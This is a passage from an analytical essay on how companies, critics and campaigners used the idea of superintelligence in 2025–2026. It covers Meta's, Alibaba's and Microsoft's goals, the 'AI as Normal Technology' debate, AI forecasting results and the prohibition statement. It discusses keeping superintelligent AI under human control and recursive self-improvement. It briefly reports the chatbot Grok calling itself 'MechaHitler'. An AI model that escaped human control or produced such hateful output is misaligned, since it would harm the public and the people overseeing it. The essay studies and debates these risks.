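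The third passage that drew attention was about open source, which in AI usually means publishing a model so that anyone can run and modify it. In 2024 Zuckerberg had written that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. Now he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open-source releases. She also noted that he had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a big enough change in capabilities might make release unsafe.

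An analyst from JPMorgan had asked Zuckerberg the question on the results call. He answered that his thinking had not particularly changed, and that Meta had always released some models and kept others and would continue to do both. He said it would keep some back because the largest models were becoming too big for most people to run, so releasing them might mainly help competitors, and because "real superintelligence" would raise different kinds of safety concerns.

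Both reasons are sensible, but they undercut the rest of the letter. If Meta keeps its most capable models to itself, each person's superintelligence will run on Meta's computers. The user may direct it, but only under rules that Meta sets and can change, so control will be much more centralized than the letter implies. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 Meta was promoting open models again, though it had trained the new ones to learn from Muse Spark, a larger model that it kept to itself.

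Other critics found the vision too small. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*, contrasted the billions Meta was spending on Scale, researchers and data centres with Zuckerberg's pitch about smart glasses and friendship. Altman talked about rearchitecting society, Hassabis about the secrets of the universe, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic about the most important tool in human history. She wrote that Zuckerberg sounded as if he "just wants you to make better Reels", the short videos on Instagram and Facebook, and asked why Meta didn't at least mention curing cancer.

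Zuckerberg came closest to replying a few hours later on the call, when he said he was extremely optimistic about the economic and scientific gains that others had written about, but that history suggested the effect on individual lives would matter more. An analyst from Bernstein asked how outsiders could tell whether Meta was on track. Zuckerberg listed the quality of its people and models, how fast its other AI systems improved, and how much the leading models contributed to that, followed by the company's usual approach to products. A company with no interest in superintelligence could use the same list. Goldman's complaint is partly about taste, and a technology can be ambitious even if its proposed use is modest. But Meta had not said how anyone could tell a superintelligence from a very good assistant.

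### Alibaba's three stages

Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company Alibaba, gave a speech at its annual developer conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), by an audience member, calls the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Chinese companies had usually talked about AI more cautiously, as a tool.

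In the translation published in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), Wu defined AGI as a system with "human-like general cognitive abilities" and predicted it would free people from 80% of routine work. He said AGI now seemed inevitable, citing AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he saw it as a starting point. ASI, which "surpasses human cognition and is capable of self-iteration and evolution", would then produce "super scientists" and engineers to work on medicine, energy and interstellar travel.

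Wu described three stages. In the first, models learn from the text people have put on the internet. In the second, they learn to act, using software tools and writing code to carry out goals people set. Wu thought AI was already at this stage. In the third, AI surpasses people, which Wu thought would require two things it lacked.

One is raw data from the physical world. AI had advanced fastest in mathematics, coding and writing, where nearly all the knowledge is already in text. In other fields it mostly had second-hand summaries. Wu's example was a car company planning next year's model from customer surveys and internal meetings. He argued that an AI with access to all the underlying data about the vehicle could design a far better car than people could through any number of discussions.

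The other is self-learning. Models would build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data into it and upgrade their own architecture, so that every interaction with the world made them a little better. Unlike Zuckerberg's example, this is recursive self-improvement in the full sense. Wu said that it would come as AI spread into more of the world, but he did not say how or when researchers would get it to work.

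Wu's point about data partly answers Kevin Kelly's objection that thinking alone doesn't cure cancer. Wu agreed that a model can't surpass people by reading what they have already worked out. But Kelly asked for more than raw data. Records of last year's cars don't show how drivers will respond to a car that nobody has built, so someone still has to build it to find out. Such experiments take time, which makes a rapid takeoff less likely even if every other part of Wu's plan works.

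The commitments in the speech were about infrastructure. Alibaba was carrying out a three-year plan to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion), and Wu promised to invest more. The existing plan averages roughly $18 billion a year, about a quarter of what Meta expected to spend in 2025. Alibaba (2025) described the 380 billion yuan as previously disclosed, so the company had settled on most of the money before Wu gave this speech about its purpose.

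Wu also expected the energy use of Alibaba's data centres to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032, or about 26% a year. In the same speech he said that the world's use of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was doubling every two to three months. Even at the slower rate, it would rise tenfold in ten months. More efficient chips and models would account for some of the difference, but Alibaba's energy forecast doesn't depend on ASI and looks like the plan of a cloud company that expects strong growth.

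The claim about motive is somewhat plausible here, because Wu predicted that only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms would survive worldwide, and Alibaba sells cloud computing. Forrester, a market research firm, said ASI might be "a distant goal" but considered Alibaba's approach to its cloud business practical. However, Wu also said that Alibaba would keep publishing its models to make them the Android of AI, which gives rivals a lot for free. He was less cautious about publishing models than Zuckerberg. Wu asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own and said Alibaba was optimistic, but his speech included no plan for keeping ASI under human control.

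He presented the three stages again at another conference on 7 November. This time, according to Zhang (2025), he called them the emergence of intelligence, AGI and ASI. If the second stage was still the one he had described in September, then by his account AGI had already begun.

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. After the two companies renegotiated, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced on 6 November 2025 that he would lead a new superintelligence team. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) added that the division's chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, and other senior researchers would shift their work to the team. The renegotiated contract explains the timing better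 than any change in Microsoft's view of what was feasible.

Of the three chief executives, Suleyman was the most worried. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he defined AGI as AI that matches people at all tasks and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond them. Such a system would learn how to learn, so it would probably keep improving. Every laboratory, start-up and government in the world would have to contain and align it constantly and forever. Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how they could guarantee it was safe.

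He proposed building "humanist superintelligence" instead, which he described as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". The systems would mostly be specific to one domain and have limited autonomy, and Microsoft would not design them to beat all humans at all tasks. He suggested that a series of specialised superintelligences would be easier to align and contain than one general system, and could still deliver almost all the benefits.

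His main example was medicine. The *New England Journal of Medicine* prints a difficult case in every issue for readers to diagnose. Suleyman reported that a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO got 85% of these right, while doctors reached about 20% at most and needed many more expensive tests. That is far better than people at one hard task, and on Yudkowsky's scale it might earn a high grade in a single domain, like a chess program. Suleyman expected "medical superintelligence" within a few years, but he described its diagnostic ability as "expert level", which would not be superintelligence even within medicine.

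The proposal is right that a system that can only diagnose patients has fewer ways to do harm than one that can also write software, move money and redesign itself. But Suleyman's first application was a companion for everyone, meant to help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, and it is hard to name a domain this excludes. He also hoped that AI would help achieve fusion power, which might require the open-ended research ability he wanted to avoid. The whole plan depends on whether specialised systems can deliver nearly all the benefits of a general one, and a good score on diagnostic puzzles doesn't settle that.

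Suleyman also made serving people part of the definition of humanist superintelligence, so AI that stopped doing so would no longer count as humanist. SSI had similarly made safety part of the name of its superintelligence. A limit that others could check would be more useful, such as a list of actions the systems may not take without approval or a capability that Microsoft would refuse to build, but Suleyman named neither. He acknowledged that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, and said that dealing with this would take coordination between companies and governments.

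Suleyman told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs "would just be a crazy suicide mission" (*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, 2025). Albergotti understood Microsoft to be putting human control ahead of maximum capability. This is a real concession if Microsoft keeps to it, and neither Zuckerberg nor Wu offered one like it. The essay gives no budget, and the only resource Suleyman mentioned was a newly operational cluster of Nvidia's GB200 processors.

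### A shared goal or a shared word

| Company and date | Exact words | Definition | How it differs from ordinary products | Resources committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI, June 2024 | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | None at launch; in November 2025, a mind that can learn every job | No products sold on the way | $3 billion raised by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | "we are a superintelligence research company" | In 2023, AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" | Novel insights; faster AI research | Up to $40 billion in a SoftBank-led round; up to $100 billion in an Nvidia letter of intent; both also support ChatGPT |
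| Meta, June and July 2025 | "personal superintelligence for everyone" | "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way" | Knows its user deeply; reaches people through Meta's apps and glasses | $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale; $66–72 billion of capital spending in 2025, shared with advertising |
| Alibaba, September 2025 | "welcome the era of ASI" (translated) | "surpasses human cognition and is capable of self-iteration and evolution" | Learns from raw data and upgrades itself | 380 billion yuan over three years, previously disclosed |
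| Microsoft, November 2025 | "we're working towards Humanist Superintelligence" | "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people" | Mostly specific to one domain, with limited autonomy | One GB200 cluster named; no sum |

Microsoft also uses the word "superintelligence", but for a different goal. Meta aims to build AI that beats people at everything. Suleyman's essay describes much the same system as Zuckerberg's definition does, and says that Microsoft does not intend to build it. Microsoft instead aims to build a collection of tightly controlled specialist systems.

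The other four have more similar goals. Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI all describe AI that goes beyond people in general, and all expect AI to help build it. SSI's learner, as Sutskever described it, could also become superhuman. Their rough common goal is AI that can take over the improvement of AI and then surpass human ability in all areas. This goal is still vague, because none of the four has said how far ahead of people the system must be or what test would show that it had succeeded.

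O'Brien treated superintelligence as Meta's name for what its rivals called AGI. Surpassing people is a different goal from matching them, but the description is fair for the near-term work. A company pursuing either goal would have hired the same researchers and bought the same processors in 2025, so the larger companies' spending can't show which goal they believed in.

SSI had already made the relevance claim hard to maintain, and Meta made it harder. Zuckerberg said that Meta tells its staff to "take Superintelligence seriously" and that self-improvement was a research priority there. By the end of 2025 there were probably several serious attempts to build superintelligence. The companies' disagreement about the term, shown in the table, supports the coherence claim less than it might seem to. Companies also disagree about what counts as "natural" food, usually because of marketing rather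 than a deep problem with the concept.

Two of the leading developers preferred other words to "superintelligence". Google DeepMind, still under Hassabis, talked about AGI. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disliked that term and wrote about "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He meant a system that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could run as millions of copies, each working much faster than a person. His description was much closer to what Bostrom meant by "superintelligence" than the narrower goal for which Microsoft had adopted the word by the end of 2025.

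## 2025: the case that superintelligence is the wrong concept

On 15 April 2025, two months before Meta began hiring for superintelligence, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Such technologies can transform a society, but they take decades to do it because people and institutions have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures to contain superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

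Two weeks earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors had published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The timing was a coincidence, but readers came to treat the two texts as rivals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which Alexander and his colleagues wrote for the AI Futures Project, is the fullest reply to the essay.

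### Intelligence and power

Much like Kevin Kelly, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that species can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They go further than Kelly by arguing that intelligence would be the wrong thing to measure even if such a ranking were possible, because what matters for society is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. In the essay's summary, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they split intelligence into "capability and power". A program that picks shares well has a capability, but it has no power over anyone's money until someone gives it access to an account.

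Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people have become vastly more powerful over the past few thousand years because of tools, not biology. People today can predict an election reasonably well because they have polls, statistics, training and now AI, none of which prehistoric people had. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and a better model may improve the performance of both. They conclude that people will stay in charge, and that more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control.

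Chess shows the weakness in comparing AI with people who use AI. A person with a chess engine is as strong as the engine, since they can play whatever move it recommends. AI therefore never beats people who have AI, but only because the person no longer contributes anything, and nobody would pay them to relay the moves. The comparison is reassuring about human work only where people add something the machine lacks, and a superintelligence would, by definition, leave few such places.

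AI Futures Project answers the first step, about scales, with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is larger than a person even though size, like intelligence, is not one quantity. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide, for example, is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another. In the same way, Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

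That answers the argument about scales but not the argument about power, because the size of a jumbo jet doesn't determine who is allowed to fly it. Alexander and his colleagues address power better elsewhere in the reply, where they argue that people hand it over carelessly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system would have to prove itself on less critical work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. In July 2025 Elon Musk's social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it for facts. Alexander and his colleagues also mention that President Trump's tariffs of April 2025 matched what four popular chatbots suggested when asked for a tariff formula, though the government denied using AI.

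These cases involve weak systems and prove little about strong ones, but they cast doubt on the assumption that capability and power will stay separate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI is a tool people "can and should remain in control of", a claim that depends heavily on people choosing to keep that control.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, extended the point about tools and organisation in a talk that November. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective intelligence. This is partly right, since a large company can do things that no individual can. But people worry about AI because it can be copied overnight and run at many times its normal speed, neither of which is possible with a company.

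### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far outperforms people at some tasks, but they think there are few such tasks. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that "most tasks aren't like chess" and sorted the limits on human ability into three kinds. In chess the limit is computation, so machines win by calculating more. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task. In medical research the limit is knowledge, which nobody can get by thinking faster.

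On this basis, the essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software. It makes the same prediction about persuading others to act against their own interests. The authors think most of the remaining error in both tasks comes from the randomness of the world, and that skilled people already make almost as few errors as possible.

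A standard way to score forecasts shows what this means. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives, $p$, and the outcome, $X$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event's real chance is $q$, the expected score is

$$E[(p-X)^2] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the forecaster's error, and no forecaster can reduce the second. When the real chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21 and someone who says 60% expects 0.22, so even a superhuman forecaster would score only slightly better.

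However, $q$ depends on what the forecaster knows. A better poll moves it towards 0 or 1 and shrinks the "irreducible" term. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, acknowledge that this minimum falls as data and training improve. They claim that forecasting needs little computation, so a well-trained team with simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information from the available data.

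Alexander and his colleagues see no reason why the minimum should be at the level people happen to have reached. They suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor would have wrongly named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters in 1980, individual "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified) in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. They concede that forecasting is a well-chosen example, where there may be little room for improvement.

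In mid-2025 the prediction looked safe. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs contests between professional forecasters and AI systems, headlined its first-quarter results "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". By late 2026 the professionals' lead had almost disappeared. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared teams of ten professionals and the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about as small that spring, down from 20 points a year earlier.

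AI systems also climbed the rankings of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of about 550 entrants in summer 2025, and one built on Claude came 33rd in a field twice that size in spring 2026. Both bots finished in the lower half of entrants who answered most of the questions. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026).

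A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute states its conclusion in the title of *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). *The copier line*, an analysis of the same data, also finds that parity fits better than AI superiority. If Cassi, one of the leading AI forecasters, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still get a result at least this favourable by chance about 41% of the time. The analysis also found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. That is some evidence for a ceiling, though even a forecaster slightly better than the market would find it hard to demonstrate this.

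The prediction has narrowly survived. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, calls the essay's predictions on forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", but tying with professionals doesn't count as outperforming them. The Cup result is clearer evidence against the prediction, though it comes from a single contest. Many Metaculus questions are also about business rather than geopolitics, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. If people are near the limit, AI should catch up and then level off near their performance, but if they aren't, it should pull ahead within a year or two. The results so far fit both possibilities, whereas in 2025 they seemed to rule out the second.

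Persuasion is harder to check, because a proper experiment would involve talking people into harming themselves.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about both tasks, they need many more examples like them. Yudkowsky's scale has a grade, "optimal", for tasks where nothing can do much better than a good human, so a few such tasks are compatible with superintelligence. AI Futures Project also points out that a machine only as capable as the brightest people would still be formidable if it thought many times faster than they do and its owners could make as many copies as they liked. Narayanan and Kapoor have to answer that most copies would be waiting for something outside the computer, which is the subject of the rest of their essay.

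### From capability to adoption

The essay separates the invention of an AI method, such as the large language model, from innovation, which means making products with it. Adoption comes next, when a person or organisation decides to use a product. Diffusion, the slowest part, includes the changes in jobs, companies and laws that let whole industries benefit. Each stage has speed limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor think better models remove few of them.

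Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of how safety slows progress. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Medicine is slow for the same reason. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor had also listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

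They distrust headline figures for chatbot use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They add in the guide that nearly a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

Writing in Prospect in June 2025, Ethan Zuckerman used radiology to support the argument of "AI as Normal Technology". In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Since then, the Mayo Clinic has put more than 250 AI models to work, mainly in radiology, and it now employs 55% more radiologists. Zuckerman is sympathetic to the paper's argument and objects only to the word "normal".

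Alexander and his colleagues reply that the most aggressive users set the pace and don't wait for a hospital committee. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which legal professionals' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The guide gives a much lower figure for medicine, from an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two figures for doctors must be measuring different things, and neither is much evidence of how far the work itself has changed.

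Adoption in hospitals and law firms may matter less than adoption by governments, armed forces and, above all, AI companies, which are the most important adopters in the AI 2027 scenario. An AI laboratory is lightly regulated, knows how to use its own models and can start using a new one the day it is ready. If AI speeds up AI research there, capability could grow very fast while the rest of the economy is still learning to use AI. This is the strongest reply to the essay because it is compatible with nearly everything in the essay about hospitals and offices.

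In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to "building and deploying powerful AI systems" lie outside the systems. For example, a better-designed system can't make a drug trial go faster. They also think researchers are nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, partly because AI research tends to concentrate on popular ideas and neglect others. But they concede in a footnote that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

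The answer is much more convincing about deploying a superintelligence than about building one. Medical research needs patients and economic research needs people, but AI research mostly needs computers, code and experiments on models, which a large developer already has. Those experiments take time and computing power, so progress could still be slow. But that limit would be inside the industry, and companies were spending tens of billions of dollars to ease it.

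### The September guide and the companies' goals

Narayanan and Kapoor published the guide on 9 September 2025 because readers kept misunderstanding the essay. Many had taken "normal" to mean dull or predictable. They wrote in the guide that powerful technologies usually have social effects nobody foresaw, and gave a recent example, the emotional harm some people suffered from flattering chatbots. Other readers had come to view the essay more favorably after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them that August. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was strange, since they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so by their own account neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the theory.

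That makes the theory robust but rather hard to test. AI Futures Project complained that it could not get a date from Narayanan and Kapoor. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said pretty much like 2025, and they declined to write a scenario for 2035 or 2045. They regard such forecasting as meaningful only to people who already accept the other side's assumptions. The guide calls Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but notes that his predictions about its effects on society mostly were not. Narayanan and Kapoor see no coherent middle position between the two views and write that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

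*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that "normal" is the wrong word if systems very like AGI could replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, which Narayanan's comments seemed to allow for. The guide partly accepts this criticism, saying that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

Neither text treats the companies' stated goals as evidence that superintelligence is coming. The essay's first footnote cites OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence", alongside Bostrom, as an example of the outlook the essay opposes. The guide looks at what the companies were doing rather than at their stated goals. GPT-5 chose which model should answer each question, which helped ordinary users more than it advanced the frontier, and OpenAI was sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John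 Deere. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that companies were reluctantly coming to see products, rather than a race to AGI or superintelligence, as the path to success.

The claim was oddly timed, since OpenAI and Meta had just declared superintelligence their aim. It is sensible to judge companies by their conduct rather than their slogans, but the conduct was mixed. OpenAI sold chatbots to farmers and also used the income to train its next model. Alexander and his colleagues counted the companies' stated goals as evidence. They quoted Altman's remark that the most significant use of advanced AI may be "to do faster AI research", and took it as an admission that some laboratories were working on an intelligence explosion. The remark shows what the laboratories were attempting, but leaves open whether they could do it.

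Narayanan and Kapoor make the first two of the four claims in the speculation charge together. The guide describes superintelligence as "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", which is a more careful position than Kelly's because it also answers someone who supplies a clear definition. They come close to the relevance claim when they describe companies turning to products, but their argument doesn't need it. They once held the part of the motive claim that concerns distraction, which is that worrying about superintelligence draws attention from more immediate harms, but they have since repudiated it.

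### O'Sullivan's political criticism

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, took up the claim about motive that Narayanan and Kapoor had dropped. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema on 9 December 2025, he argues that the story of a coming superintelligence is "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power".

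Altman and Musk both warn that AI could be catastrophic, and both run companies that build it. O'Sullivan argues that the warning makes them look like guardians society can't do without, which gives them a reason to ask for enormous investment, little regulation and decisions made by a few people. It also helps to justify high valuations for companies that have yet to show steady profits. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in 2023, Microsoft and the staff sided with him and the board lost. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that the company's mission gives way when it conflicts with making money.

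The story also has to make superintelligence sound inevitable, so that people discuss who should build it and not whether anyone should. O'Sullivan notes that experts have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. A forecast of five to 20 years, the range Sutskever had given the month before, is close enough to justify investment now and far enough away that nobody has to answer for it. Money and researchers then follow the forecast, which leaves other kinds of AI short of both and helps the forecast come true.

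The argument that superintelligence is a self-fulfilling prophecy is the best part of the essay, and OpenAI had supplied evidence for it in 2023 by giving inevitability as a reason to build superintelligence. It also separates O'Sullivan from people who think superintelligence is a fantasy, since a prophecy can't fulfil itself if what it predicts is impossible. He accepts that companies are racing to build it, so he rejects the relevance claim and treats their goals as evidence of strategy. He is sceptical about the timing, but he does not make the feasibility claim, and he says his proposals don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. He also doesn't call the concept meaningless. He credits Bostrom with organising incoherent fears into a rigorous framework, but complains that the framework made wild speculation look scientific.

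The last part of O'Sullivan's argument is that governments focus on hypothetical future systems and neglect the workers affected by existing ones. Software tracks the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers and can fire the slow ones. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of abuse all day to train filters. As examples of this neglect, O'Sullivan cites the British taskforce on frontier AI and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which put its heaviest duties on developers of the largest models. The order is an awkward example, because President Trump had revoked it in January 2025.

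Superintelligence may have dominated speeches and magazine covers, but most AI research and legislation dealt with other problems. AI Futures Project had already published the most useful figures on this, in reply to a milder complaint by Narayanan and Kapoor about research funding. It estimated that papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the major AI conferences, and that Microsoft alone had over 400 people working on responsible AI, against perhaps 125 alignment researchers in all companies combined. The second number is rough because it was extrapolated from a 2022 estimate. AI Futures Project added that, as of mid-2025, no bill on catastrophic misalignment had become law, and that most AI bills dealt with bias, privacy and similar problems.

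Profit also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell believe the story. O'Sullivan attributes their belief to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation. Its donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk, and its members have taken jobs in government. Funding can explain how an idea spread without showing that it is false, and many of the people funded wanted the companies to slow down. O'Sullivan wants much the same. His proposals include requiring developers to demonstrate safety before they deploy a system and limiting the most dangerous AI research through international agreements.

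## October 2025: the call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter that asked laboratories to pause, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement, a single sentence with a short preamble, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the project has "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably". Thousands of people had signed it seven weeks before O'Sullivan proposed a less blunt measure, international limits on dangerous AI research.

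According to the preamble, the reason for the prohibition is that many leading AI companies have "the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade". The feared results range from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction. People who made the relevance claim had said that nobody was building superintelligence, but companies had since announced that they were.

### What the statement would prohibit

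The demand covers development as well as release, so a company could not build a superintelligence even for internal study. It does not apply to other AI. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took the demand to mean that, under present conditions, nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. The 2023 letter was much broader, since it asked for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4.

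The two conditions are harder to define. Both must hold before the prohibition is lifted, but the statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether they do. The first requires scientists to agree on how a machine will behave before anyone has built it. Regulators want similar assurance about a new drug, but a drug can be tested on a few people first. Thezvi, who signed, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for an acceptable level of risk. A reader of the post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Probably few have, but inventors have rarely said that their own product might kill everyone, as some AI developers have.

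The institute was also inconsistent about what it wanted to prohibit. The preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition, but the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to "most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would fit the announcement but not the preamble.

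The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said in the announcement that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description is reasonable if developers can meet the conditions within a few years, but if they need fifty, the requirement will have nearly the same effect as a ban.

### Who signed, and who did not

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research led to modern deep learning, signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed, and so did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former president of Ireland, the Pope's adviser on AI, two evangelical leaders, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

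The signatories did not all mean the same thing by superintelligence. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "turn us all into slop junkies" and said that this was what technology companies meant by the term. He was objecting to products that the statement would not ban. Stephen Fry, another actor, said that superintelligence would by definition be a power people could neither understand nor control, which would make the statement's first condition impossible to meet.

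The Future of Life Institute launched the statement with hundreds of names. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 that day, and the institute soon announced over 15,000. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter later reported more than 50,000. By about the end of October the count was almost 65,000, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Growth then slowed sharply, and the count in July 2026 was 71,390, about 10% higher after almost nine months. Some 5,000 of those signatures came through the petition site Ekō, which seems to check signatures less strictly, according to plex's (2025) forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*.

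Neither the announcement nor the newsletter names anyone who runs OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or SSI, and the institute would surely have publicised such a signature. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, which said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but committed them to nothing. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter and now ran the AI company xAI, is also missing from both the announcement and the newsletter. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign.

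The Center for AI Safety argued that critics used to dismiss superintelligence because it lacked mainstream scientific and public support, and that the signatures showed opinion was changing. The signatures are good evidence that concern about superintelligence is not fringe. They are weaker evidence about whether it is feasible, because signatories such as Prince Harry, unlike Hinton, have no relevant expertise.

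### The poll

Because one of the two conditions was public support, the institute released a poll alongside the statement. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of sampling error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", so the poll was about superintelligence in the usual sense.

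The headline figure of 64% combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with about 34% who would allow it only after developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% were ambiguous, and 16% would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

The other headline figure, 5%, covers only people who chose "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents it as support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development. But companies were already developing AI through normal business processes, so 16% is a better estimate of support for the status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which counts everyone who was unsure as an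 opponent.

The wording may also have raised the 64%. Respondents read that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warned of extreme risks, though the description also mentioned enormous benefits. If the questions came in the same order as the published results, respondents had already rated a list of benefits and a list of risks that included human extinction. "Only once it's safe" is also an easy answer when it doesn't require giving anything up. Asking people to choose between more safety testing and faster medical research would have been more informative.

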